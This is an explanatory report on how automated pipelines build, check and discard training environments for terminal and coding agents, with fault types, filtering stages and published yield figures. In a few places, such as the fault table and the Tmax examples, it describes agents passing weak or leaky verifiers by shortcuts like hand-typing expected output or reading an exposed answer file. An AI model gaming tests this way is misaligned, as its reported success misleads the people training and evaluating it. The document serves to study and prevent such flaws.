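# Reported rejection and defect rates in automated environment synthesis pipelines

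## How a generated environment is built, checked and discarded

Automated environment synthesis is the use of language models to write practice tasks for training other language models. The models in training are agents, which issue a command to a computer, read the output and choose the next command until they declare the job done. Each task comes with its own small computer and automatic marking, and the whole package is called an environment. In 2026, groups at Meta, Salesforce, Tencent and the Allen Institute for AI, among others, published pipelines that generate hundreds or thousands of environments with little human review. The pipelines also discard many environments, and some of the builders report how many. These figures are an imperfect measure of how often machine-written environments are faulty, because pipelines discard some sound environments and keep some faulty ones.

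### The parts of an environment

In a small invented task, the agent's instruction is to count the failed logins for each user in /app/auth.log and write the result to /app/failed.csv, with the columns "user" and "count". The agent works in a container, an isolated Linux system built from a short recipe, usually a Dockerfile. Here the container holds little besides the log. The reference solution is a stored script, perhaps four lines long, that does the job correctly and is never shown to the agent. The verifier is a set of tests that run after the agent stops. They compare the counts in failed.csv with the correct ones and record a reward of 1 or 0.

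*LiteCoder-Terminal* (Peng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) keeps these four parts in one directory, with a fifth file that sets time and memory limits. Some pipelines use fewer parts. *Endless Terminals* (Gandhi, Garg and colleagues, 2026) stores no reference solution. It keeps a hidden list of file contents, paths and expected end states, and a model writes the tests from that list.

Reinforcement learning uses many such tasks. The agent attempts a task several times, the verifier scores each attempt, and training makes the better-scoring behaviour more likely. Several common methods compare attempts at the same task, so a task that every attempt passes or every attempt fails gives the agent nothing to learn from. Gandhi and colleagues say existing terminal benchmarks contain hundreds of tasks at most, which they consider far too few. *Tmax* (2026), by Ivison, Yin and colleagues, uses 500 training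 steps, with eight tasks per step and 32 attempts at each task. That comes to 4,000 task slots and 128,000 attempts, without allowing for tasks that training skips because all 32 attempts scored the same. This volume also makes faults more harmful, because an agent with 32 tries at a task has 32 chances to find a shortcut that the tests reward.

### Five kinds of fault

The log-counting task can go wrong in at least five ways.

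| Fault | Meaning | Example in the log-counting task |
|---|---|---|
| Broken | The environment does not build or run, or its tests reject the reference solution | The Dockerfile installs a package that no longer exists |
| Unsolvable | No agent that follows the instruction can satisfy the verifier | The tests look for the result in /app/out/, a folder the instruction never mentions |
| Vacuous verifier | The verifier passes when the agent has done no work | The tests check only that auth.log exists |
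| Weak verifier | The verifier accepts some incomplete or wrong work | The tests check only that failed.csv exists and has two columns, so invented counts pass |
| Leaky | The agent can read the answer or the hidden tests in the instruction or the initial environment | A file with the correct counts sits in /app |

Yao, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Generalizable Behaviors for Terminal Agents*, examined the environments of the Tmax collection and printed some of the faulty ones. In one, the tests require a reference program that is missing from the container, so the task can't be solved as written. Another asks for a script that derives a report from repaired configuration files, but the tests never run the script and only check the report for certain lines, so an agent could pass by typing those lines in by hand. A third asks the agent to find three events by investigating a video,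 a compiled program and a recording of network traffic, but a file in the agent's home directory already lists the events.

A verifier can also be too strict but leave the task solvable, if it rejects only some correct solutions. Yao and colleagues describe another case in which the instruction calls for a web server that listens on 127.0.0.1:8080, but the tests search the configuration for a pattern that matches the bare port number and not the full address. They classify this as a mismatch between instruction and verifier. Verifiers seem to be too lenient more often than too strict. *Veritas* (2026), which includes an audit of the official verifiers of several benchmarks, describes defects of both kinds, most of them lenient.

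### The stages, and which faults each one catches

Production usually starts with a description of the task. To keep the drafts from resembling one another, Gandhi and colleagues randomly draw a category, a complexity level and a scenario for each prompt, while Ivison and colleagues draw from nine such lists, including programming language and verifier type. Peng and colleagues already filter at this point, before building a container. A language model reads only the description and rejects tasks that have no clear success criterion, need a graphics processor or an outside login, or are plainly infeasible, such as writing an operating system kernel overnight. This filter can't catch faults in the task's files, which haven't been created yet.

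*T1* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) reverses this order. It starts from a task accepted in an earlier round, lengthens the reference solution first, and then updates the container, tests and instruction to match.

**Container build.** A model writes the container recipe, and the pipeline tries to build it. In *Endless Terminals*, the model also writes preliminary tests of the starting conditions, such as whether a file is in place or a process is running. If these tests fail, the output goes back to the model for correction, for up to three rounds. The pipeline discards any task that still has no valid container. This catches the most obviously broken environments, but a container can build successfully and still lack a file that the tests don't check for, as with the missing reference program above.

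**Test writing.** The risk at this stage depends partly on what the model is given. Peng and colleagues generate the tests after the reference solution, and they note that such tests can easily overfit to it, accepting what that script produces and rejecting other valid answers. They therefore prompt the model to draft each check and then consider whether it would pass a lazy student who submits an empty file or made-up data, or fail an expert who solved the task by a different route. If either is true, the model revises the check. This addresses both weak and over-strict tests, which is more than most stages attempt. Both cases are hypothetical, though, and the mechanical check at the end of the stage confirms only that the expected files exist.

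**Fail-to-pass check.** This is a check that the tests fail on the initial state and pass after the reference solution has run. Write V(s) for the verifier's result on a system in state s, with 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. If s₀ is the untouched container and s* is the container after the reference solution, the check requires

V(s₀) = 0 and V(s*) = 1.

The first condition catches vacuous verifiers. The second catches environments whose stored solution fails the tests. Descriptions of pipelines often mention only one. Gandhi and colleagues apply the first because they have no stored solution to run. Yang and colleagues describe the second, which they check in a fresh sandbox, allowing a limited number of repairs before they discard a task.

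The check covers only two states, before and after the reference solution runs, but a real agent may leave the container in many others. Suppose the log-counting tests check only whether failed.csv exists. They return 0 before the reference solution and 1 after it, so this weak verifier passes. *Arctic-SWE* (2026) describes the same problem in software-repair tasks, which consist of a bug report, a test suite and a stored fix. Standard validation typically never scores a wrong fix, so it often misses loose tests. Unsolvable tasks can also pass. If one model wrote both the solution and the tests, and both use a folder that the instruction doesn't mention, the solution passes but every agent that follows the instruction fails. The check also misses leaked answers, because a leak changes neither result.

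**Solver attempts.** Some builders next let a strong model try the task. Gandhi and colleagues give OpenAI's o3 sixteen attempts and keep the task if at least one succeeds, which removes roughly half of all candidates. Yao and colleagues allow GPT-5.4 two attempts. One success shows that the environment runs and that the verifier can be satisfied. Failures are harder to interpret, and Gandhi and colleagues concede that their filter removes tasks beyond o3's ability along with the invalid ones. The method also favors flawed environments, because a lax test or an exposed answer makes success more likely. Ivison and colleagues skip this stage because they consider it expensive and their training procedure already ignores tasks on which every attempt fails.

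An **LLM judge** reads an environment's files and labels the environment sound or defective. Yao and colleagues' judge reads the instruction, the tests and the container recipe without running anything. It assesses whether a competent agent that faithfully follows the instruction could understand the task and pass, then gives one of eight verdicts: clean, or one of seven faults that include weak verifiers, leaks, mismatches and ambiguity. Yang and colleagues' judge scores eight weighted dimensions, and agreement between instruction and verifier has the largest weight, at 20%. It also rejects a task outright for hidden requirements, leaked tests, shortcuts in the solution or a verifier too weak to confirm the goal.

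A judge can flag weak tests and leaks directly, which neither the fail-to-pass check nor the solver attempts can do. But it only reads files and doesn't run the environment, so it cannot be sure that an image builds or that a suspected shortcut earns the reward. *Veritas* deals with the second problem by confirming a finding only after someone has run a counterexample against the real verifier. Fixed rules take less compute than a judge, and *Training Needs Trustworthy Worlds* (2026) compares the two on synthetic web environments with known defects. The rules were seldom wrong when they flagged a defect, but they missed many. A single pass by a language model found more defects but also led to more false repairs.

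**Repair.** A pipeline can try to repair a faulty environment instead of discarding it. Ivison and colleagues give the environment and its label to GPT 5.6 Sol, which writes stricter tests or cleans up the container. They do this for weak verifiers, leaks and mismatches between instruction and verifier, and drop everything else that the judge faulted. Yang and colleagues let the repair step change only the instruction, which can fix a hidden requirement by telling the agent about it but can't strengthen a weak test. Any repair can also introduce a new fault, so later checks are important. Yang and colleagues audit the tasks again after repair. Ivison and colleagues check that the images still build and have their dependencies, and note that the judge does not necessarily reassess a repaired environment.

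### Rejection rate and defect rate

The rejection rate is the share of candidates entering a stage, or the whole pipeline, that the builders discard there. The yield is the share they keep, or one minus the rejection rate. The defect rate is the share of environments in a stated pool that have a fault, whether or not anyone detects it. Builders can calculate the rejection rate and yield from their logs, but they have to estimate the defect rate.

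The rejection rate and the defect rate can differ widely. In the Tmax collection, the judge labelled 1,125 of the 14,601 original tasks as clean and the other 13,476, or 92.3%, as faulty. The builders repaired 12,440 of the faulty tasks and dropped 1,036, for a rejection rate of 7.1% and a yield of 92.9%. If the judge was right, the rejection rate understates the defect rate of the original pool by a factor of thirteen. The judge may have been wrong about many of the faulty tasks, however, so 92.3% is an estimate. In *Endless Terminals*, the rejection rate at least partly overstates the defect rate, because an unknown portion of the discarded half consists of sound tasks that o3 found too hard.

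A task reported as "rejected" may not have been discarded. In the pipeline described by Yang and colleagues, the judge accepted 5,902 of 15,000 tasks, called 3,251 borderline and rejected 5,847 (39.0%). But 6,875 tasks were then repaired, more than the number rejected, and the finished collection also contains 15,000 tasks. The 39.0% is therefore best read as the share that the judge rejected at that stage, not the share that was discarded.

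Anyone training on the finished collection needs to know the residual defect rate, which is the defect rate among environments that passed every filter. The number of discarded environments does not give this rate directly.

### A worked example: 1,200 machine-learning tasks

*Synthetic Sandbox for Training Machine Learning Engineering Agents* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives one of the clearer sets of counts. Its environments ask an agent to train a predictive model on a small dataset and submit its predictions. The verifier is a scoring script that compares the predictions with hidden labels and grants part of the reward for each threshold the score passes (median, bronze, silver and gold). The researchers started from 60 existing competition tasks and had language models move them to new subject areas and add noise, which gave 1,200 task specifications. Three stages then removed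 some of these.

| Stage | Tasks entering | Tasks kept | Discarded | Rejection rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generating the data | 1,200 | 1,119 | 81 | 6.8% |
| Building the evaluation environment | 1,119 | 1,106 | 13 | 1.2% |
| Sanity check on the thresholds | 1,106 | 912 | 194 | 17.5% |
| Whole pipeline | 1,200 | 912 | 288 | 24.0% |

The stage rejection rates add up to 25.5%, more than the total rejection rate, because each later stage works from a smaller base. Multiplying the stage yields gives the overall yield: 0.9325 × 0.9884 × 0.8246 = 0.76.

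The first two stages test whether code runs, and both allow retries. A model had up to five attempts at each task's data script and up to three at its evaluation environment before a rejection was counted. The 6.8% figure is therefore the share of tasks that had no working data script after five attempts. The share of individual scripts that crashed was presumably higher.

The sanity check accounts for two-thirds of all the discards, and it tests something narrower than its name suggests. Let s₁ be the hardest threshold, sₖ the easiest, and s_sample the score of a dummy submission filled with random predictions. For a measure on which higher is better, a task survives only if

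s₁ > s₂ > … > sₖ and s₁ > s_sample.

The thresholds come from baseline methods that the pipeline trains and scores, and each dataset has only 50 to 200 examples in total. With so few examples in the hidden test set, a better method can tie with a worse one or lose to it by luck, and either result breaks the strict order the check requires. Zhou and colleagues call the 194 tasks that fail the check corrupted, but some may well have had usable data and badly calibrated thresholds.

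The second condition can also let through tasks with weak verifiers, because it compares the dummy submission only with the top threshold. A task passes even if random predictions beat the silver threshold, as long as they fall short of gold. Under the published reward weights, a correctly formatted submission of random guesses on such a task would earn 0.9 out of a possible 1.0: 0.3 for running, 0.5 for the three lower thresholds and 0.1 for format. The funnel does not show how many of the 912 surviving tasks, if any, have this flaw.

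None of the three stages uses a solver or an LLM judge, so the 24% also excludes mismatches between the task description and the scoring script. Zhou and colleagues also ran four models of known ability on 64 randomly chosen tasks and recovered the expected ranking, with Claude 4.5 Sonnet winning 92.9% of its pairwise comparisons. This is decent evidence that the tasks measure skill on the whole, but the gap between the best model and the rest is wide enough that it would still appear if a fair number of the 64 tasks were faulty.

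## Build failures, retries and the choice of denominator

The simplest fault an environment can have is that it doesn't build or run. This is also the easiest fault to find, since a pipeline only has to start the build and check the result. Many builders publish their success rates, which range from about 2% to 100%. Much of the spread comes from what the builders started with, how many tries they allowed and what they counted, so a higher rate doesn't necessarily mean a better pipeline.

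The lowest yields come from pipelines that build environments from existing software. *SWE-Compass* (Xu, Deng and colleagues, 2025) tried to turn about 50,000 pull requests, which are proposed changes to a project's code, into coding tasks. A pull request that fixes a bug and adds tests for the fix supplies both a reference solution and a verifier, so the pipeline only has to build a container in which they run. About 2% of the automated builds succeeded. *daVinci-Env* (Fu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) processed roughly 572,000 pull requests and kept 45,320 environments, or 7.9%. *Large-Scale Terminal Agentic Trajectory Generation from Dockerized Environments* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) used whole repositories, each containing all of a project's files, and built containers for about 17% of those it had selected.

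Two other groups measured build tools on fixed sets of projects. *DOCKSMITH* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) trained a model to write and repair Dockerfiles. *Graph-Guided Repository Environment Construction* (Pan, Zhang and Zhang, 2026) gave an agent a graph of everything a project needs, which the agent updates as it installs software.

Success rates are higher where a model writes the software itself. *GUI-GENESIS* (Cao, Ran and colleagues, 2026) rebuilt tasks from phone apps as small web applications, and 82.65% of these passed a check within five attempts. *Infinity Synthetic Environments for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) started with the names of 100 popular websites and had a model invent everything else, including the database and the agent's tools. Between 86.8% and 88.3% of the components ran when the model was GPT-5, and 99% to 100% ran when it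 was Claude 4.5 Sonnet.

| Builders | Source material | Unit counted | Success rate | Attempts allowed | Fate of failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues, automated stage | Pull requests in ten languages | Pull request | About 2% | Initial build | Sent to 30 human experts |
| Xu and colleagues, after expert fixes | The same pull requests | Pull request | About 8% | Rebuilds after manual fixes | Discarded |
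| Fu and colleagues | Python pull requests | Pull request | 7.9% | Repeated repair by agents | Discarded |
| Wu and colleagues | Repositories that a scoring model had selected | Repository | About 17% | Build from an existing Dockerfile | Discarded |
| Zhang and colleagues | Benchmark projects in nine languages | Benchmark task | 39.7% | Repeated repair by agents | Scored as failures |
| Pan and colleagues | 200 Python repositories | Repository | 81.0% or 59.3%, depending on the metric | Repeated repair up to a step or time limit | Scored as failures |
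| Cao and colleagues | Screenshots and actions from phone apps | Task with its own web application | 27.4% at first, 82.65% in the end | Five | Last version kept |
| Wang and colleagues | Invented scenarios | Component of an environment | 86.8% to 88.3% with GPT-5 | Up to five rounds of correction | Some errors tolerated |

### Existing software and invented software

The pipeline has to discover what existing code requires. Pan and colleagues point out that a project rarely lists all its requirements in one place, and that some only appear during installation. Installing a Python package may reveal that a compiler is missing, and adding the compiler may reveal that a system library is missing too. A module's name can also differ from the name of the package that provides it. In their example, a project imports a module called docx, which comes from a package called python-docx. An earlier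 build agent, Repo2Run, lost track of the difference and installed the wrong package.

A model that invents an environment avoids most of these problems because it chooses the requirements. Wang and colleagues' environments all run on Python and SQLite, a simple database system. Cao and colleagues tell their model to replace requests to outside services with a local database, so that each application works offline. Neither pipeline has to find the old version of a library that someone else's code depends on.

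Effort also varies a good deal among the pipelines that use existing code. Xu and colleagues extracted the required packages from each project's configuration files and assembled the Dockerfile programmatically. Fu and colleagues used cooperating agents to explore the repository, write the Dockerfile and test script, and read the logs. When a build failed, the log-reading agent sent the error back to the agent responsible. Many builds in a pilot study had failed because downloads timed out, so the team also prepared base images for Python 2.7 and 3.5 to 3.14 and copied each project from a local store.

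Both projects ended near 8% by coincidence. Xu and colleagues had 30 experts read the build logs and fix missing packages, version conflicts and similar faults by hand, which raised the number of working containers from about 1,000 to about 4,000. The experts fixed only about 3,000 of the 49,000 failures, or 6%. Fu and colleagues used no human repair, but they worked only with Python, which was one of the easier languages for automated builds in tests by Zhang and colleagues.

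Failed builds of existing software are expensive. Fu and colleagues spent $891,000 on construction, or $1.56 for each pull request processed and almost $20 for each environment kept. Wang and colleagues paid about 57 cents per environment in model fees, and Cao and colleagues about 27 cents. With fees this low, a builder can easily afford to retry when a draft fails.

### Retries

The figures from Cao and colleagues show how much retries can change a success rate. For each of 1,118 tasks, a model writes a web application with a reward function in its code, then reviews that code. It also writes a script that performs the ideal sequence of actions in a browser to confirm that the buttons work and the reward appears. If the check fails, the pipeline generates the application again, up to five times in total. The published percentages convert to the following counts.

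| Attempt | Tasks entering | Tasks passing | Success rate of this attempt | Share of all tasks passed so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,118 | 306 | 27.4% | 27.4% |
| 2 | 812 | 247 | 30.4% | 49.5% |
| 3 | 565 | 164 | 29.0% | 64.1% |
| 4 | 401 | 111 | 27.7% | 74.1% |
| 5 | 290 | 92 | 31.7% | 82.3% |

(The percentages for the separate attempts add up to slightly less than the 82.65% that Cao and colleagues give as the total. The difference is four tasks.)

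The same data give three failure rates. About 73% of first drafts failed, 71% of all drafts failed, and 17% of tasks had no passing draft after five attempts. Only the last is the kind of per-task failure rate that most builders report.

The success rate hardly changes from one attempt to the next. If every attempt succeeds with the same probability p, the share of tasks that pass within k attempts is

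1 − (1 − p)^k.

With p = 0.289, the average over all attempts, this gives 81.8% after five attempts, very close to the actual 82.65%, and 96.7% after ten. The ten-attempt figure may be too high, since a few tasks may be impossible for the model, but it shows that the actual figure depends heavily on the decision to stop at five.

Most builders publish only the final rate, which sets loose limits on how often first drafts fail. Write f₁ for the share of tasks that fail on the first attempt and fₖ for the share that fail all k attempts. If each retry has the same chance of success as the first attempt at that task, then

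fₖ ≤ f₁ ≤ fₖ^(1/k).

The lower limit applies if the failing tasks can never succeed and all the others succeed on the first attempt, and the upper limit applies if all tasks are equally difficult. In the machine-learning pipeline of Zhou and colleagues, 6.8% of tasks had no working data script after five attempts, so between 6.8% and 58% of first drafts may have crashed. For the web applications, the same calculation gives an upper limit of 70%, slightly below the true figure of 73%. The tasks seem to have been about equally difficult for the model, or else the later attempts benefited a little from the earlier ones.

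Retries also give faulty environments more chances to pass. In the pipeline of Cao and colleagues, the same model writes the application and the script that checks it, so a pass on the fifth attempt may come from a better application or an easier script. Suppose, for illustration, that the model can't build a task correctly and each faulty version has a 5% chance of passing anyway. The pipeline would accept 5% of such tasks after one attempt and 23% (1 − 0.95⁵) after five. A builder who allows more attempts without changing the check should expect some increase in the share of faulty environments accepted.

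It isn't always clear whether a published rate was measured before or after retries. Wang and colleagues describe their rates in one place as first-attempt success and in another as reflecting self-correction, in which the model receives the error message and rewrites the failed component. The rates are almost certainly first-attempt rates, because they are consistent with the reported average number of trials per component. If 88.3% of databases worked on the first trial and the rest each took one more, the average would be 1.117, and the published figure is 1.12. The same calculation gives 1.118 for the sample data and 1.132 for the environment code, against published figures of 1.12 and 1.13. If 11.7% of databases had still failed after five trials, the average would be at least 1.47.

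But each of these rates covers only one component. An environment needs a working database, sample data and code, and if failures in the three are independent, 0.883 × 0.882 × 0.868 = 67.6% of environments had all three working at the first attempt. That is far higher than the 27.4% for the web applications, but the test is also easier, because a component only has to run without an error, whereas a web application has to let a script complete the whole task and collect the reward.

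Some figures come with too little detail for this kind of reconstruction. One large language model developer reports a Docker construction accuracy of over 90% for several thousand terminal tasks. An agent had inspected and repeatedly revised these tasks to make sure they built reliably, so the figure probably describes the revised versions. The first drafts may have failed to build much more often.

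### Selection before the count

Removing unpromising repositories before the first build can raise the success rate. Wu and colleagues collected 899,741 repositories, favoring those that already had Dockerfiles. A model then scored every code file from 0 to 1 on how complete and executable it looked, and the team discarded repositories that averaged below 0.2. They built 32,325 containers from the remaining 196,051 repositories, a success rate of 16.5% (which they round to 17%). As a share of all the repositories collected, the rate is 3.6%.

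In a test of the scoring model, 9% of randomly chosen repositories with Dockerfiles built successfully, compared with 19.5% of those that scored above 0.5. The score clearly helps predict which repositories will build, but selecting by score raises the success rate without producing more environments. If the 9% rate held for the whole collection, about 81,000 repositories would have built, so selection removed roughly 49,000 that would have worked. This estimate is rough because some of the collected repositories may have had no Dockerfile. Selection was probably still worthwhile, because it avoided about 700,000 builds, most of which would have failed.

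Xu and colleagues also selected projects strictly. They required at least 500 stars (GitHub's bookmarks, a rough measure of popularity), more than 200 copies by other users, more than 1,000 issues and pull requests, recent maintenance and unit tests that run. Their 2% success rate therefore describes popular, maintained projects rather than average ones on GitHub. Average projects might do worse because many are abandoned or incomplete, or better because many are small.

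In choosing their 200 repositories, Pan and colleagues gave priority to projects that a screening agent could not set up within ten steps, which made the set harder. They then had Claude Code, a coding agent running Claude Opus 5, try three times to build a working environment for each project, to learn how many tests a correct setup should find. A project on which all three attempts failed would have no reference count, so the set presumably contains no such projects. Their 81.0% is best read as the success rate on difficult projects that a strong agent had already set up. The rate would probably be lower on projects not already known to be buildable.

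Often only the size of the finished collection is easy to find. *SWE-Universe* (2026) names low production yield as one of the main obstacles to building environments automatically, and reports 807,693 environments built from pull requests. Fu and colleagues list two other large collections, SWE-rebench V2 with 32,700 tasks and Scale-SWE with 100,000. These totals don't show how many candidates failed, because a large collection can come from an efficient pipeline or from a very large supply of pull requests.

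Dividing one published total by another can also give a misleading yield. Zhang and colleagues describe a training set of about 200,000 pull requests in ten programming languages and, separately, a collection of more than 30,000 verified environments in more than twenty languages. The environments can't all come from those pull requests, so the ratio of the two totals, about 15%, is not a yield.

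### What counts as a success

Zhang and colleagues tested their model on Multi-Docker-Eval, a benchmark in which an agent has to set up real projects. The agent submitted an environment for 58.28% of the tasks. The environment passed the fail-to-pass check in 39.72% of all tasks, or 68% of those with a submission. The agent submits an environment when it considers the work finished, so if a pipeline skipped the fail-to-pass check, about a third of the environments it accepted would be broken. Claude Sonnet 4 solved fewer tasks overall on the same benchmark, but 75% of its submissions passed.

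Programming language can affect the pass rate more than the choice of builder. The same trained model passed the check on 63.3% of Go projects, 51.3% of Python projects, 19.1% of Java projects and 15.6% of C++ projects. A pipeline limited to Go would therefore have about four times the pass rate of one limited to C++, using the same tool.

Even the ranking of languages depends on what the builders test. In the counts published by Wu and colleagues, C++ repositories had a higher success rate than Python ones, 18.9% against 13.8%. Their pipeline usually starts from a Dockerfile that the project's developers wrote, and it counts a container as a success once it builds. The benchmark, which ranks the two languages the other way, requires a model to write the Dockerfile and the result to pass the fail-to-pass check. These differences may well explain the reversal, though the two sets of projects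 also differ.

The 7.9% yield reported by Fu and colleagues also depends on the fail-to-pass check. They kept an environment only if it passed that check and an agent confirmed from the logs that the test script had run the tests and did not contain a hard-coded result. They also excluded tasks already in two other collections. The remaining 92.1% is therefore a rejection rate for the whole pipeline. It includes pull requests whose containers built successfully, so it is higher than the share of builds that failed. A further step, a form of solver filtering, cut the collection to about 9,000 environments of suitable difficulty.

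Another problem arises when the number of tests is not fixed in advance. Suppose a project has 400 tests, and the container lacks a library that 150 of them need. The test program may find only the other 250. If all of these run, the environment scores 100% on the tests it found and 62.5% on the tests it should have found. Pan and colleagues established their reference counts to prevent this. They report two measures from earlier work, a build success rate and a setup success rate. Their tool scores 81.0% on one and 59.3% on the other. This gap of almost 22 points is more than twice the tool's lead over its best competitor on either measure.

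The failure rate also depends on whether builders count pull requests or repositories. Fu and colleagues' 45,320 environments come from about 12,800 repositories, or about 3.5 per repository, while Scale-SWE has about 19. If a project can't be installed at all, every pull request from it fails, so a few large projects can greatly change the rate per pull request while barely affecting the rate per repository. Failures within a collection are therefore not independent, and a random sample of tasks gives less information about the failure rate than its size suggests.

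Finally, an environment that runs may still have bugs. Wang and colleagues had two language models inspect 100 of their finished environments, and the models found bugs in 74% and 83% of them. Most of these bugs were probably minor. A manual inspection found that 44% of the bugs came from unusual inputs that the code didn't handle and 14% from conflicts with the database's rules. The two models judged that bugs made 14.0% and 11.5% of tasks impossible to complete. During training, about 4% of attempts ended in an environment error.

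In these tests, the model with the higher build rate also had the larger share of buggy environments. Claude 4.5 Sonnet's environment code ran in 99% of cases, compared with 86.8% for GPT-5, but the inspection found bugs in 89% of its environments and 83% of GPT-5's. Claude 4.5 Sonnet did have fewer bugs per environment, 2.1 compared with 2.7. It also appears to have inspected the environments, including its own, so the comparison is weak evidence for ranking the two models. The results are better evidence that a model can have a build rate near 100% and still produce many environments with other faults.

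### What happens to the failures

Fu and colleagues discard environments that fail, but Cao and colleagues describe their practice inconsistently. In describing their method, they write that only environments that pass the browser test enter the training pool. In reporting their results, they say they kept the last version of each failed task so that their agents trained on the same tasks as agents that practised in the real apps. Their largest experiment used all 969 training tasks, which fits the second account.

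The pipeline's success rate was 82.65%, but it kept the 17.35% of environments that failed, so its yield was 100% and its rejection rate was zero. If the failures were spread evenly across the training and evaluation tasks, about 168 of the 969 training environments never passed their own check. Some of these may have been sound, because the check also fails when the application works but the test script is wrong.

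To save money, Wang and colleagues also allowed up to 10% errors in each stage of their pipeline. Their 1,000 scenarios became 1,000 environments, so they seem to have discarded few or none at this point. If the 10% refers to environments, and errors in the three tested stages are independent, up to 1 − 0.9³ = 27% of environments could contain at least one component that never ran correctly. The actual share may be much smaller, since 10% was the maximum. They acknowledge that a stricter limit would improve quality at a higher cost. During training, the language model that decides the reward can attribute a failed attempt to the environment instead of the agent, but the attempt still earns a reward of zero, the same as an error by the agent.

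Manual repair also makes the figures harder to interpret. After the experts had finished, 8% of the pull requests collected by Xu and colleagues had a working container, but about three-quarters of those containers had initially failed the automated build. The 8% therefore includes the work of 30 people as well as the automation. A team that copied only the automated part should expect a rate nearer 2%, or nearer the 7.9% of Fu and colleagues if it also adopted their agents and their restriction to Python.

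### The same environment on another machine

An environment that works for its builders may fail elsewhere. Before training on SWE-rebench, an earlier collection of 21,300 tasks from real repositories, Fu and colleagues ran its reference solutions ("gold patches") on their own computers. They dropped 2,500 tasks, or about 12%, because some environments "fail to execute the gold patch under our infrastructure", which left 18,800. The share dropped is similar to the 15.3% of released tasks that *Arctic-SWE* rejected on execution.

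Fu and colleagues do not break the 2,500 failures down by cause. Their own construction process limits each container to four processor cores, 24 gigabytes of memory and 200 gigabytes of storage. If they used similar limits here, tests that need more memory or have tight time limits could fail on their machines and pass on others. Network access is another possible cause, because some tests and builds contact outside servers, which may be blocked or no longer offer the same files. Some environments may also have been unreliable from the start and passed the original check by luck.

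A task that needs 32 gigabytes of memory works on a larger machine, so counting it as defective would overstate the collection's defect rate. But a task that depends on a package no longer available online is broken for everyone who has to rebuild it. Without a breakdown by cause, the 12% is only the share of tasks that one team could not use at one time.

Builders can reduce the problem but probably can't remove it. Pan and colleagues repeat the whole installation in a fresh environment before accepting it, which catches repairs that existed only in the agent's working container. Fu and colleagues store each finished container image so later users don't have to download and install the packages again. Neither measure ensures that another machine has enough memory or the right network access. It therefore makes sense to rerun every reference solution before using a downloaded collection,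 and to report the losses separately from those of the original pipeline.

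## Unsolvable tasks and filtering by solver attempts

An environment can build and run without errors and still contain a task that no agent can pass. Builders mainly check for this by confirming that the verifier accepts a reference solution, or that a strong model succeeds at least once in k attempts. Both checks remove impossible tasks, but the second also removes sound tasks that are too hard for the model, and it tends to keep tasks with lax tests.

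### What each test proves

A passing reference solution proves that some series of commands can bring the container to a state the verifier accepts, but the solution may rely on requirements that the instruction leaves out.

A solver sees only the instruction and the container, so its success is better evidence that the instruction is sufficient. But the solver may have guessed or found a shortcut. Suppose the tests require a folder name that the instruction omits, and an agent happens to choose it in 5% of attempts. A filter that keeps any task solved at least once would keep 5% of such tasks after one attempt each, but about 56% after sixteen (1 − 0.95¹⁶).

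If the reference solution fails the tests, then the solution, the tests or both need repair. A solver's failure is harder to interpret. The task may be impossible, but the solver may also lack the skill, run out of turns or have trouble with its harness, the program that relays commands between the model and the container. Ivison and colleagues removed 509 of the 5,648 tasks in TerminalTraj, a collection built from GitHub repositories, because a utility in those tasks' containers lacked an option that their harness uses. A solver filter run through the same harness would have rejected all 509, or 9% of the collection, as unsolvable.

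### Sixteen attempts by o3

*Endless Terminals* has no reference solutions, so the solver is its only test of solvability. The pipeline allows up to three rounds of container repair and requires the finished tests to fail on the untouched container. Then o3 attempts each task sixteen times. Gandhi and colleagues report that this last stage discards roughly half of all candidates. Since 3,255 tasks remain, about 6,500 must have reached the solver. They don't report how many tasks were lost to failed containers or to tests that passed on the untouched container, so the rejection rate for the whole pipeline may be higher than half.

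o3 succeeded in all sixteen attempts on about half of the tasks that were kept. Of the candidates that reached the solver, o3 therefore never solved about 50%, sometimes solved about 25% and always solved about 25%.

Limits on the agent can also make a sound task count as unsolvable. The agent issues one command at a time, has a limited number of actions and can't use interactive programs such as the text editor vim. It would fail all sixteen attempts at a task that needs such a program or more actions than the limit allows.

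### Hard tasks and defective ones

If a solver passes a task with probability p on each independent attempt, it fails all k attempts with probability

(1 − p)^k.

An unsolvable task has a p of zero, so the filter always discards it. The filter also discards many solvable tasks when p is small. The table gives the chance of discarding a solvable task for the numbers of attempts mentioned in this section and the first.

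| Chance of success per attempt | 2 attempts | 8 attempts | 16 attempts | 32 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 98% | 92% | 85% | 72% |
| 5% | 90% | 66% | 44% | 19% |
| 10% | 81% | 43% | 19% | 3% |
| 20% | 64% | 17% | 3% | 0.1% |
| 50% | 25% | 0.4% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |

With sixteen attempts, the filter discards 44% of the tasks that o3 would solve one time in twenty. At the 95% confidence level, sixteen failures in a row are consistent with a success rate as high as 17%.

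Whether this explains many of the discards in *Endless Terminals* depends on how many such tasks the pipeline produced. The tasks that o3 solved exactly once give a clue. For tasks with success chance p, the expected ratio of those with no success to those with exactly one is

(1 − p)^16 / [16p(1 − p)^15] = (1 − p) / (16p).

At p = 0.05, tasks should produce about 1.2 complete failures for every single success. Gandhi and colleagues say only that the partly solved quarter of candidates covers a range of difficulties. If these tasks are spread evenly from one to fifteen successes, about 1.7% of all candidates had exactly one. Tasks with p = 0.05 could then explain the discarding of only 2% of candidates, and tasks with p = 0.01 about 10%. For difficulty alone to explain the full 50%, p would have to be about 0.002.

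This estimate is rough because the true number of single successes could easily be two or three times higher. Still, it suggests that most of the discarded tasks were either impossible or so hard that o3 would solve them in well under 1% of attempts. More attempts would have rescued few of them. The estimate doesn't distinguish impossible tasks from very hard ones. A stronger solver would help more than further attempts by o3, because it may easily solve tasks that o3 can't.

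### Tmax without the filter

Ivison and colleagues released the Tmax collection without a solver filter, so it still includes unsolved tasks, although the builders had already repaired or dropped every task that their judge faulted. During training, a 9-billion-parameter model makes 32 attempts at each task, and the procedure replaces tasks on which all the attempts earn the same reward until it has eight usable ones. On average, five to seven tasks per step have no successful attempts, which Ivison and colleagues put at roughly 40% of the tasks tried. Counting only these tasks and the eight usable ones gives 38% to 47%, but the share is somewhat lower if other tasks were replaced because every attempt succeeded.

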